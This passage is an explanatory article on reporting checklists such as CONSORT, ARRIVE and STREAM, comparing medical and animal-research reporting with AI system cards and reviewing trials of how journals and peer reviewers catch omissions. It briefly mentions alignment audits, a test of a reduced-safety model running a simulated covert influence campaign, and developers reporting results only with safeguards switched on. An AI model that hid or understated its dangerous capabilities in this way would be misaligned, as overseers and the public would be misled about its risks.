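# Reporting checklists, AI system cards and automated checks for missing information

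## Reporting checklists, system cards and what counts as an omission

A reporting checklist is a list of the items that a report of a study or test should state. Medical journals have used such lists since the 1990s. Two of the best known are CONSORT, for randomised trials (experiments in which chance decides which patients receive which treatment), and ARRIVE, for experiments on animals. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, the safety tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards around it. These can leave out the same kinds of information, but checklists for them are much newer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and cited CONSORT as a precedent.

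### CONSORT and ARRIVE

A paper is often a doctor's only evidence of how the researchers in a trial chose patients, assigned treatments and counted results, and many papers leave out part of this information. These gaps matter because incomplete reporting may go together with biased estimates of how well a treatment works. Two initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, took up the problem in 1994 and led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. The statistician Douglas Altman gave the reason for it that year: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done".

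CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a flow diagram. The items follow the order of a paper, from the title to the limitations, and include who paid for the trial, how the researchers decided on the number of patients, how they handled missing data and what harms they saw. The diagram shows how many people enrolled, how many went into each group, how many dropped out and how many the analysis included.

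A standing executive group maintains both the checklist and SPIRIT, its counterpart for trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial starts). For the 2025 revision, the group collected published criticisms of the 2010 version and surveyed 317 people in three rounds about possible changes. Thirty experts then discussed the results at a two-day meeting. The revision added seven items, including ones on data sharing and how the researchers assessed harms.

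The ARRIVE checklist (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) dates from 2010. Omissions are a particular concern in animal research because ethics committees approve experiments by weighing the harm to the animals against the benefit to society, and an experiment that nobody can evaluate or repeat may never deliver the benefit. *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020) revised the checklist. It was produced by a working group led from the NC3Rs, a British research centre concerned with the use of animals in science. It divides 21 items into an "Essential 10", without which readers cannot judge whether the findings are reliable, and a "Recommended Set" of 11 that adds context, such as housing, ethical approval and funding. The working group hoped that editors who could not check everything would at least check the Essential 10.

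More than a thousand journals had endorsed ARRIVE by 2020, typically by recommending it in their guidance to authors and reviewers. Many journals and the main associations of medical editors endorse CONSORT. Some journals also have authors submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears in the manuscript, a step that Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend.

For some items, a reader can see in seconds whether the information is there. Under item 2 of CONSORT, for example, authors give the name of the trial registry, the trial's identifying number and the date of registration.

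Item 18, allocation concealment, is harder. Suppose a hospital assigns patients from a random list of "drug" and "placebo", and the doctor who enrols them can see the next entry. A doctor who believes in the drug might hold back a very sick patient until a "drug" slot comes up. The list is still random, but the groups no longer are. Concealment means keeping the next entry hidden until the patient has joined the trial and received an assignment. A central telephone or computer service can do this, and so can sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed containers. (Blinding is a different precaution, with its own item: it keeps people unaware of the assignment afterwards.)

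Suppose a paper's only description of allocation concealment is "we used sealed envelopes". It doesn't specify whether the envelopes were opaque, so someone might have been able to read them against a lamp, or whether they were numbered, so a doctor could perhaps have put one aside and opened the next. One careful grader will accept the sentence and another will mark an omission. To narrow such disagreements, the CONSORT group publishes an expanded checklist with the critical elements of each item, and a companion paper by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, with the reasoning behind each item and published examples of good reporting.

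### From model cards to system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, which the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, summarised what belongs in a model card: basic facts about the model, its intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones, its performance for different groups of people and in different settings, its training and testing data, and ethical caveats. Meta used the name "system card" in 2022 for a broader document, because several models often work together in one product and separate cards for each do not show what the product does. OpenAI similarly argued to NTIA that the document should also cover usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse, since a system's effects depend partly on them. Developers now publish much the same kind of document as a model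 card, model report, system card or safety card.

The early cards followed no common checklist and varied a great deal. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data with percentages (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from Wikipedia and so on). For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to distinguish a developer that is hiding information from one that does not have it.

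Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a far larger document. It opens with tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It found the model far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers in AI research. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, and refers to a separate Risk Report of August 2026 for the full assessment.

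The system card next covers hacking ability and the safeguards against its misuse, then the model's answers to harmful requests. Some of these results are unflattering. In long conversations, for example, the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance. When tested as an agent, acting on a computer by itself, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic also disclosed that it ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

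The card also includes an outside evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted the summary, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final wording. It also said that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Statements like these help anyone checking for gaps because they show what the evaluation did not cover.

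Alignment tests have become a large part of system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported record scores on an audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and referred readers to the card for details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, runs to more than 200 pages. Nearly fifty cover alignment, 27 cover the model's own possible welfare, and forty cover general capabilities such as programming and mathematics. Other developers write less. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

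Even a 200-page system card may not contain everything a developer has reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains that the company splits its findings between system cards, one for each release, and Risk Reports, which cover all its models together and discuss safeguards in depth. Someone grading a card therefore has to decide beforehand whether an item counts as reported when it appears only in a Risk Report. A milder version of this problem arises under CONSORT, which calls for every item to appear somewhere in the article, in enough detail, and welcomes online supplements for what does not fit.

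### Endorsement, compliance and quality

Saying that a journal "uses ARRIVE" can mean that it endorses the checklist, that its authors submit completed checklists, or that its papers comply with the list. Endorsement is a statement of support, and the journal may or may not check that authors follow the list. A completed checklist is a form on which the authors themselves have marked where each item appears in their paper. Compliance is the share of applicable items that the paper reports adequately, and full compliance means all of them. Somebody has to check the paper against the list to establish compliance.

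Authors can complete a reporting checklist without reporting any more in the paper itself. The journal *PLOS ONE* ran a randomised trial in which it asked authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist at submission. Staff did not verify the forms, and reporting in the published papers did not improve, according to Percie du Sert and colleagues. Nothing about AI makes this less likely. A developer could endorse STREAM, attach a completed copy of its template to a system card and still leave half the items unanswered in the text.

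A high compliance score is easy to misread as a sign that the underlying work is good. Under ARRIVE, for example, authors should describe their rules for excluding animals and explain how they controlled for distorting factors such as cage position. If they had no such rules or controls, they should say so. A paper can therefore fully comply with an item by reporting that the researchers took no precaution. Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument", and McCaslin and colleagues likewise limit STREAM to the quality of reporting.

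A fully reported test can still be a bad test. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes testing how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The score fell in the range that the company associates with a more serious level of risk. But the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning it was so easy that it could not separate strong models from stronger ones. Anthropic reported all this and called the result inconclusive. This is good reporting of weak evidence about influence campaigns, and readers can see the weakness only because the company disclosed the reasons for it. When a sound test is described too thinly, outsiders have no grounds for trusting it, even though it may deserve trust.

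### Three kinds of omission

An omission is an item that applies to the study or test but that the document leaves out or reports too vaguely to use. CONSORT's item on how researchers achieved blinding does not apply to a trial without blinding, and STREAM's questions about human graders do not apply to a test that software graded. The right label for such items is "not applicable", and a grader who counts them as missing will make a careful document look worse than it is.

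A test the developer never ran is different from one it ran but left out of the card. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explained that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability. An uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. Critics may think the company should have run one anyway, but that is a complaint about the testing rather than the card. Without Anthropic's explanation, a reader could not tell whether the company had skipped the trial or had run it and withheld the result.

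The simplest omission is a missing detail about a test that the document reports. For example, a developer might give a model's score on a set of biology questions but not say how people score on them. Without a human score or some other point of comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers do not consistently provide human comparisons, even where they are highly relevant.

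A **vague item** is one that the document mentions, but in words too vague for a reader to use. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports of models that score "above human average", with no clear account of who the humans were. Beating first-year students is a different finding from beating working virologists. The envelopes in the imaginary trial and Llama 2's "new mix" of training data are other examples. Graders disagree most about vague items because they must decide how much detail is enough.

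A document can omit a whole test, or an unwelcome result from one. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which in the early 2000s obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, while many patients faced a substantial cardiovascular risk. They also describe how an AI developer could publish results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

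A reader with a checklist can find missing or vague details in the description of a reported test, because the checklist shows what the description should contain. Software can attempt the same check. Neither can detect a test that the developer left out, because every item on the checklist concerns the tests that the developer chose to describe. A card with five well-described tests looks the same whether the developer ran five or nine. Occasionally, a later edit adds a test whose absence readers could not have detected. After first publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic added an entire evaluation, WebArena, which tests how well a model carries out tasks on websites. The changelog does not give the date of the test, so Anthropic may have run it only after publication.

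## What a journal's checklist tells you about the paper

How well a journal's papers follow a checklist such as CONSORT or ARRIVE depends on how the journal uses it. Some journals only endorse the checklist, some ask authors to fill it in, and a few have someone compare the paper with it. Endorsement predicts slightly better reporting at best, and asking authors for a completed form adds very little. Reporting does improve when editors or specialists check the paper, though most papers still leave something out.

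### Journals that endorse a checklist

Most of the evidence on endorsement concerns CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers collected 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. Where the data allowed, they compared endorsing and non-endorsing journals on 27 measures of reporting: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details of blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers used. The largest significant difference on a single item was for allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately.

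A ratio like this doesn't show how common adequate reporting is. If 20% of trials in other journals described concealment adequately, about 36% would do so in endorsing journals, and any given paper there would still probably lack an adequate description. Turner and colleagues called reporting "sub-optimal" even in journals that endorsed CONSORT.

None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may simply have had better editors or attracted better-run trials. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials including people with transient ischaemic...* (2018), a review of stroke trials, offers some reassurance here: endorsement went with more complete reporting even after an adjustment for the journal's impact factor. It's also unclear what "endorsement" meant in practice. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it had published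 a supportive editorial, recommended CONSORT in its instructions or required a completed checklist, and they could not find out which journals checked anything. (Three of the five reviewers were also leaders of the CONSORT group, as they disclosed.)

The wording of a journal's instructions is a poor guide to what its authors do. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (2025) compared the instructions of leading kidney journals, which ranged from "must adhere" to "encourage". All the instructions mentioned CONSORT, but only three of the trials in the review did, and only one came with a completed checklist.

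The evidence for ARRIVE is weaker still. In *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018) compared five journals that mentioned ARRIVE in their instructions with two that did not. They graded 236 papers on how fully they reported items on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief. About half the papers were from 2009, the year before ARRIVE appeared, and half were from 2015. No paper reported every item. The average share of items fully reported rose from 55.3% to 60.5% in the supporting journals and from 51.8% to 60.2% in the other two.

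Reporting had therefore improved a little everywhere, and by 2015 there was no overall difference between the two groups. Some of the largest changes happened in the journals that did not support ARRIVE, where the share of papers with a full ethical statement rose from 37% to 82%. The averages may hide some benefit from ARRIVE, since full reporting of sample size rose from 4% to 21% of papers in the supporting journals and only from 1.5% to 5.5% in the others. But the study covered only seven journals, so one or two active editors could account for that difference. *'Invisible actors'* (2022) surveyed mouse cancer studies only in journals that endorsed ARRIVE, which were expected to set a benchmark for the rest, and found compliance "extremely poor".

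### Journals that ask authors to complete it

Asking for a completed checklist should improve reporting more than a line in the instructions does, because the author has to go through the items one at a time. The *PLOS ONE* trial of ARRIVE, known as IICARus, tested this. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the full results.

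Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research, 845 to a checklist request and 844 to the journal's normal handling. Authors in the checklist group received an email telling them to complete the ARRIVE checklist, with the page on which they had addressed each item, before their manuscript could advance. The journal sent one reminder to those who did not reply and then let their manuscripts through anyway. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know that a trial was under way. *PLOS ONE* went on to accept 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, which is a slip.)

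To grade the papers, the team split ARRIVE's 20 items into 38 sub-items and turned those into 108 questions. Eight questions did not count towards compliance, because two only sorted papers by type and six covered information that the team decided ARRIVE did not strictly require. Two trained readers scored each paper without knowing its group, and a third settled their disagreements.

No manuscript in either group complied fully. The median paper reported 36.8% of the applicable sub-items in the control group and 39.5% (about 15 of 38) in the checklist group. Only the sub-item on the animals' husbandry (light cycle, temperature, food, water and so on) improved significantly, with 74.1% of papers in the checklist group describing it, against 52.1% of the controls. One plausible reason is that this sub-item lists the details to report, and an author can look them up and add a sentence.

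The request may have had other effects that the trial could not detect. The researchers had planned it to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on a sub-item, and they corrected strictly for testing 38 sub-items. Reporting was at least slightly higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38. In a further analysis without formal tests, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group stated whether animals were assigned at random, against 29.1% of controls, and 7.6% included a sample size calculation, against 3.5%. Reporting of blinding hardly differed. The pattern was much the same among the 301 authors who sent a checklist, so the result did not depend on the 31 who never did.

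A completed form may go with a slightly better paper, but it doesn't come close to guaranteeing a complete one. An author's claim of compliance isn't much better evidence. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) covers 250 animal studies from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen papers claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none came near full compliance, and only three of the eighteen included a checklist. There were contradictions between the forms and the papers, and some entries marked welfare assessments or the animals' health as "not relevant", although these matter in any experiment on live animals.

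*A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour in the open field* (2023) covers pain research in rodents. Of its 181 studies, 25 claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, and three of those supplied a checklist. One of the three still did not report a sample size calculation, the criteria for including animals or whether the researchers had excluded any. Of the other 22, 13 mentioned random assignment, but only five described how they had done it.

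### Why authors tick items they have not reported

Some journals publish the checklist that authors submitted, so readers can compare it with the paper. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually...* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for 12 randomly chosen trials in three such journals. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, such as the one for trials that randomise whole groups of people, but none of their authors had used it. The other six had used the right checklist. The researchers checked six core items in each, and only one paper matched its checklist on all of them.

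Twelve trials are far too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show how it happens. In one trial, the authors ticked the checklist item for allocation concealment, and the paper explained that they had made a card for each possible sequence of test conditions and picked one "blindly" for each participant. They probably believed this answered the item, but a reader still can't tell how they kept each assignment hidden. Blanco and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "random", which some authors used in its everyday sense, as in one paper's description of a nurse who "randomly opened" an envelope.

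A checklist's wording can also mislead. The 2010 version of CONSORT included the item "if done, who was blinded". An author whose trial had no blinding could reasonably think there was nothing to report, but a reader judging the risk of bias needs to know that nobody was blinded. Blanco and colleagues recommended deleting "if done".

The form makes it easy to tick an item falsely. *PLOS ONE* required authors to give the page on which they addressed each item. An author who has mentioned the subject somewhere can honestly enter a page number, however vague the passage is. Nobody checks the form against the paper, so a mistake has no consequences for the author, whereas a blank might delay publication. Kousholt and colleagues thought that the entries they saw reflected either very little time spent on the form or little knowledge of animal welfare. Ignorance and haste probably explain more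 of the false ticks than dishonesty does, although the forms alone are not enough to establish this.

Timing may also matter, since authors usually see the checklist when they have already written the paper and want to submit it. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates...*, tried introducing the checklist earlier by building its items into templates that authors could use while writing. They found no reliable evidence that this improved reporting more than advising authors which checklist to use.

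An unverified form can even do some harm. Blanco and colleagues suspected that editors and peer reviewers feel reassured by a completed checklist and check the paper less carefully themselves.

### Editors who check the paper

In May 2013, the *Nature* journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their manuscripts. The checklist was the publisher's own, not ARRIVE, and editors worked hard to get authors to complete it. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (NPQIP Collaborative Group, 2019) compared papers from before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar subjects from other publishers.

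The group concentrated on four items in experiments on live animals: random assignment, blinding, sample size calculation and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. Before the change, none of 203 papers in the *Nature* journals covered all the items that applied to them. Afterwards, 31 of 189 did (16.4%). Among the other publishers' papers, 1 of 164 did so before the change and 1 of 189 after it. The table gives the results for each item after the change. An author could satisfy three of the items by stating that the researchers had not taken the precaution, so the first column shows how many papers said the researchers had taken it.

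| Item | *Nature* journals: precaution taken and described | *Nature* journals: item reported in some way | Other journals: item reported in some way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 11% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 23% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 15% | 64% | 3% |
| Exclusion of animals | not applicable | 31% | 12% |

These changes are much larger than any in IICARus. Most of the gain came from authors stating that they had not taken a precaution, which is useful to a reader but doesn't make the experiment better. Reporting improved far less for experiments on cells and tissue outside the body, where the share of complete papers rose from zero to 3.3%.

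The study was observational, so it can't show that the form caused the change. Editors probably paid more attention to reporting in general after May 2013, and many of the matched papers came from journals with fewer resources than *Nature*. Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017) made a closer comparison in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*. They compared *Nature*, which asked for an updated checklist with every revision, with *Cell*, a journal of similar standing that required none, and again found better reporting at *Nature*. Neither study separates the effect of the form from that of the editors, though what happened at *PLOS ONE* is a reason to credit the editors more. The NPQIP group never saw the completed forms, so it could not tell whether editors had let incomplete ones through or had accepted descriptions that its own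 readers later rejected.

In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of checking in a small randomised trial of 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. All the manuscripts came with a completed CONSORT checklist, but on average they still adequately reported only between four and five of eight core items. For half of the manuscripts, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked the paper against the eight items and wrote specific requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the peer reviews. A typical request was to state who was blinded and not just call the trial "double-blind".

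After revision, the manuscripts that received these requests averaged 7.01 out of 8, and the others averaged 5.68. The difference was 1.43 items after adjusting for initial scores (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine manuscripts returned with the requests answered, six reached the full score. Only one manuscript in the control group had a full score, and it already had that score before revision.

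The main weakness is the size of the trial. The journal also rejected three manuscripts in each group after peer review, and the researchers had to assign those a score. They gave high scores to those that were poorly reported at first, because they counted rejecting such a paper as a success for the journal. Without the rejected manuscripts, the benefit was slightly larger, at 1.75 items. It disappeared only under the unlikely assumption that all the rejected manuscripts in the control group would have become perfect and none of those in the other group would have improved.

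Checking eight items took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. *PLOS ONE* was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year when Hair and colleagues wrote, which helps explain why most journals ask for the form but don't check it.

A journal's stated policy doesn't show whether anyone does this work. In *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 journals by how strictly their instructions enforced reporting checklists. Only three reached the top level, which required a mandatory form and explicit verification or consequences. Strictness did not correlate significantly with how often authors said they had used a checklist. Two of the top-level journals were eye journals. In *JAMA Ophthalmology*, 84 papers named a checklist, compared with 70 for which the researchers thought one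 was suitable. In the *American Journal of Ophthalmology*, 51 papers named one, compared with 264 for which one was suitable.

This is weak evidence against enforcement. The researchers read the instructions in October 2025, but the papers from three of the four specialties dated from 2019, and a paper can name a checklist without complying with it. Still, it's a good reason to ask a journal what its editors do with the form before trusting a strict-sounding policy.

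### "Better than before" and "complete"

The results so far look contradictory. Checking clearly helps, yet hardly any paper is complete. Much of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a checklist has 108 items, as many as the questions in IICARus, and a paper has a 95% chance of reporting each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it reports all of them is

$$0.95^{108} \approx 0.004$$

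or about 0.4%. The average paper in this imaginary journal reports 103 of the 108 items, which would be far better than anything in the studies above, and yet 996 papers in every 1,000 are incomplete. For half the papers to be complete, authors would have to report each item 99.4% of the time.

"No manuscript achieved full compliance" is therefore a less damning result than it sounds. Among 332 papers from the imaginary journal, we would expect only one or two to be fully compliant, and there is about a one in four chance that none would be. The worrying result in IICARus is the median compliance of under 40%.

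Assuming independence probably makes complete papers look rarer than they are. An author who takes care over blinding is likely to take care over sample size too, so omissions tend to occur together in the same papers. In the extreme case, the same 5% of papers contain all the omissions and the other 95% are complete. The *Nature* figures show a milder version of this pattern. Multiplying the rates for the four items (68%, 63%, 31% and 64%) predicts that 8.5% of papers would cover all of them, but 16.4% did. Part of the gap arises because some items did not apply to some papers, so those papers had fewer chances to omit something.

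Assuming that every item has the same chance of being reported errs in the other direction, because the share of complete papers can't exceed the share that report the least-reported item. In IICARus, this was a sub-item asking for a description of the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment. Only one of the 672 papers reported it adequately, so at most one could be complete.

Readers learn very little from a verdict of "incomplete" on a long checklist. They learn more from the share of items reported and from which items are missing, since omitting the randomisation method is a bigger problem than omitting the humidity of the cages.

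### ARRIVE 2.0 and CONSORT 2025

Shorter lists are easier to complete. If each item had an independent 95% chance of being reported, about 60% of papers would report every item on a ten-item list, such as the ARRIVE 2.0 Essential 10. Each of those ten items includes several details, though, so a paper can easily cover an item only in part.

*Reporting preclinical gene therapy studies in the field of Niemann-Pick type C* (2025) reviewed work on a rare inherited disease and found that only three of the papers mentioned ARRIVE, although four of the journals told authors to comply with it. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* (2024) found that 32% of 384 orthodontic animal studies published between 2018 and 2023 lacked a sample size calculation, compared with more than 90% of the *PLOS ONE* papers in IICARus. The two teams graded papers differently,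 which may explain part of the difference.

It is too early to say much about CONSORT 2025, though authors have begun to use it. *Genotype-informed docosahexaenoic acid dosing based on the FADS Indel* (2026), a secondary analysis of a randomised trial, has the new checklist attached. In *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in the Journal of Korean Biological Nursing Science*, Cho and Kim (2025) applied the checklist to 22 trials published between 2011 and 2024, before their authors could have seen it. This shows which of the new items authors already reported. To find out whether the revision has changed anything, somebody will have to compare trials submitted before and after journals adopted it, and record whether the editors checked.

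## Why peer reviewers miss omitted items

Peer reviewers are outside experts who read a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. In the studies below, they found about a third of the major errors that researchers planted in trial reports, and about a fifth of the items that authors reported incompletely. Reminding reviewers of the checklist made no measurable difference, but assigning one person to apply it helped.

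### Planted errors

The best-known test of reviewers took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted 14 errors, nine of them major, into each. About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to read the papers, knowing that the papers were part of a study. Between the first and second papers, one group attended a day's workshop on judging trials, another received similar material to study at home, and a third had no training.

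In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reviewers found an average, across all reviewers, of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They noticed biased randomisation most often. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

Training helped a little, but not for long. On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found 3.14 major errors on average, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

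These counts may be too low, because a reviewer who has found enough to justify rejecting a paper has little reason to continue. One participant wrote in *Times Higher Education* that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request, but the *BMJ* never asked for one. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than the rest.

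The planted errors were methodological, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about omissions. Reviews of real manuscripts are a better source.

### What review adds to a paper

*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compares the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from journals that publish every version of a paper along with the reviewers' comments. All the journals endorsed CONSORT.

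Reviewers fixed only a small part of what was missing. Of the 59 manuscripts submitted without a description of allocation concealment, 9 (about 15%) gained one during review. Review added the method of generating the random sequence to 11 of the 46 manuscripts that lacked it, and a description of blinding to 11 of 57. Sixty of the 93 final papers did not adequately report important harms.

Authors usually cooperated when a reviewer asked. Reviewers commented on randomisation, blinding or other aspects of the design in 29 manuscripts, and in 27 of these the authors added the missing information or gave more detail. The main problem was that reviewers had not asked the other authors. They mentioned CONSORT in only 20 of the 93 manuscripts.

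Some of the reviewers' requests made the papers worse. In 15 cases, authors added analyses they had not planned before the trial, without saying so in the paper. Two authors deleted their sample size calculations after reviewers commented on them.

### A reader whose only job is the checklist

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues compared ordinary review with a narrower task in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019). They recruited 119 junior researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. After a short online course, each read one manuscript using a tool called COBPeer, which breaks eight important parts of CONSORT into specific yes-or-no questions. They also used the tool to check whether the trial's main outcome matched the one in the public registry. The researchers asked them to spend no more than 30 minutes on the task.

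The comparison used comments that the journals' own reviewers had already written about the same 119 manuscripts, with an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. Pairs of experienced systematic reviewers (people who collect and assess all the trials on a question) independently judged which items were actually incomplete.

Omission recall is the share of real omissions that a reader flags, and flag precision is the share of flags that are real omissions. On the eight CONSORT items, the junior researchers had an omission recall of 86%, compared with 20% for the ordinary reviewers. The junior researchers also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the adequately reported items, compared with 23% for the ordinary reviewers. The table gives the results for five of the eight items.

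| Item | Omissions found: junior readers with the tool | Omissions found: ordinary review | Adequate items wrongly flagged: junior readers with the tool | Adequate items wrongly flagged: ordinary review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Random sequence | 76% | 34% | 15% | 23% |
| Allocation concealment | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Blinding | 57% | 20% | 24% | 16% |
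| Harms | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |

The junior researchers did very well on registration, where they only had to look for a name and a number. Their 97% for harms is much less impressive because they flagged nearly every paper, including complete ones. A likely reason is that the tool counted an item as incomplete if any detail was missing, while the systematic reviewers objected only to gaps that would have hindered their own work.

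Only about 37% of the items that ordinary reviewers flagged were actually incomplete. Since 40% of all the items were incomplete, flagging items at random would have been slightly more precise. The reviewers' comments on reporting therefore gave almost no indication of where the omissions were.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary reviewers. Nobody had asked them to check these items, and they may have noticed some gaps but thought them too minor to mention. The junior researchers also knew they were in a study. The comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from the questions, the course or having only one thing to do.

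Chauvin and colleagues measured what readers found, but not what authors did in response. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, by Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), reported a randomised trial that did follow the authors. The trial, at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica*, included 92 papers that had passed an initial round of review. All of them received ordinary reviews. For 51 of them, the authors also received comments from a senior statistician who had read the paper against a suitable checklist, usually STROBE, a counterpart of CONSORT for studies that observe people without assigning treatments.

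Three junior statisticians scored each paper's quality from 1 to 5 before and after revision, without knowing which papers had received the extra review. Scores rose in 43% of the papers with the extra review and 20% of the others. The extra review added an average of 0.25 points, but this main result was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). Four papers in the comparison group had received the extra review by mistake. When the researchers grouped papers by the reviews they actually received, the benefit was 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63).

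Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less fully than those of the ordinary reviewers. One reason may be that the statistician made so many, 13.5 per paper on average. Another may be that the suggestions came after the study was over. Authors can easily add the dates of data collection at that stage, but if they never calculated how many patients the study needed, they can only report that they didn't.

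The small *BMJ Open* trial by Blanco and colleagues had a similar result. Specific requests added 1.43 items out of eight. None of these studies is conclusive by itself, but each found some benefit from having a person apply the checklist.

### Reminding ordinary reviewers

Reminding reviewers what to check would take much less effort than adding another reader. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of such reminders. In the first, seven journals sent the reviewers of some manuscripts an extra email with brief explanations of ten important and often poorly reported CONSORT items, and asked them to request anything missing. The published papers adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not, a difference of 2.7 percentage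 points (confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0).

The second trial did the same for trial protocols and the SPIRIT checklist at *BMJ Open*. The results were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without it. Together the trials covered 421 published papers, enough to make a large benefit unlikely. A Cochrane review of research on training reviewers concluded from the same two trials that such emails probably have little or no effect.

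Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested both approaches in an earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica*, reported in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. They suggested checklists to the clinical reviewers of some papers, added a statistical reviewer to others, or did both. They estimated that suggesting a checklist raised the quality score by 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), while adding a statistical reviewer raised it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7).

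Speich and colleagues did not know at which step the reminders had failed. Some reviewers may have overlooked the email, which came separately from the journal's usual instructions. Authors may also have ignored reviewers' requests for the missing items, although Hopewell and colleagues' study of journals gives some reason to doubt this.

### Why an omission escapes a reader

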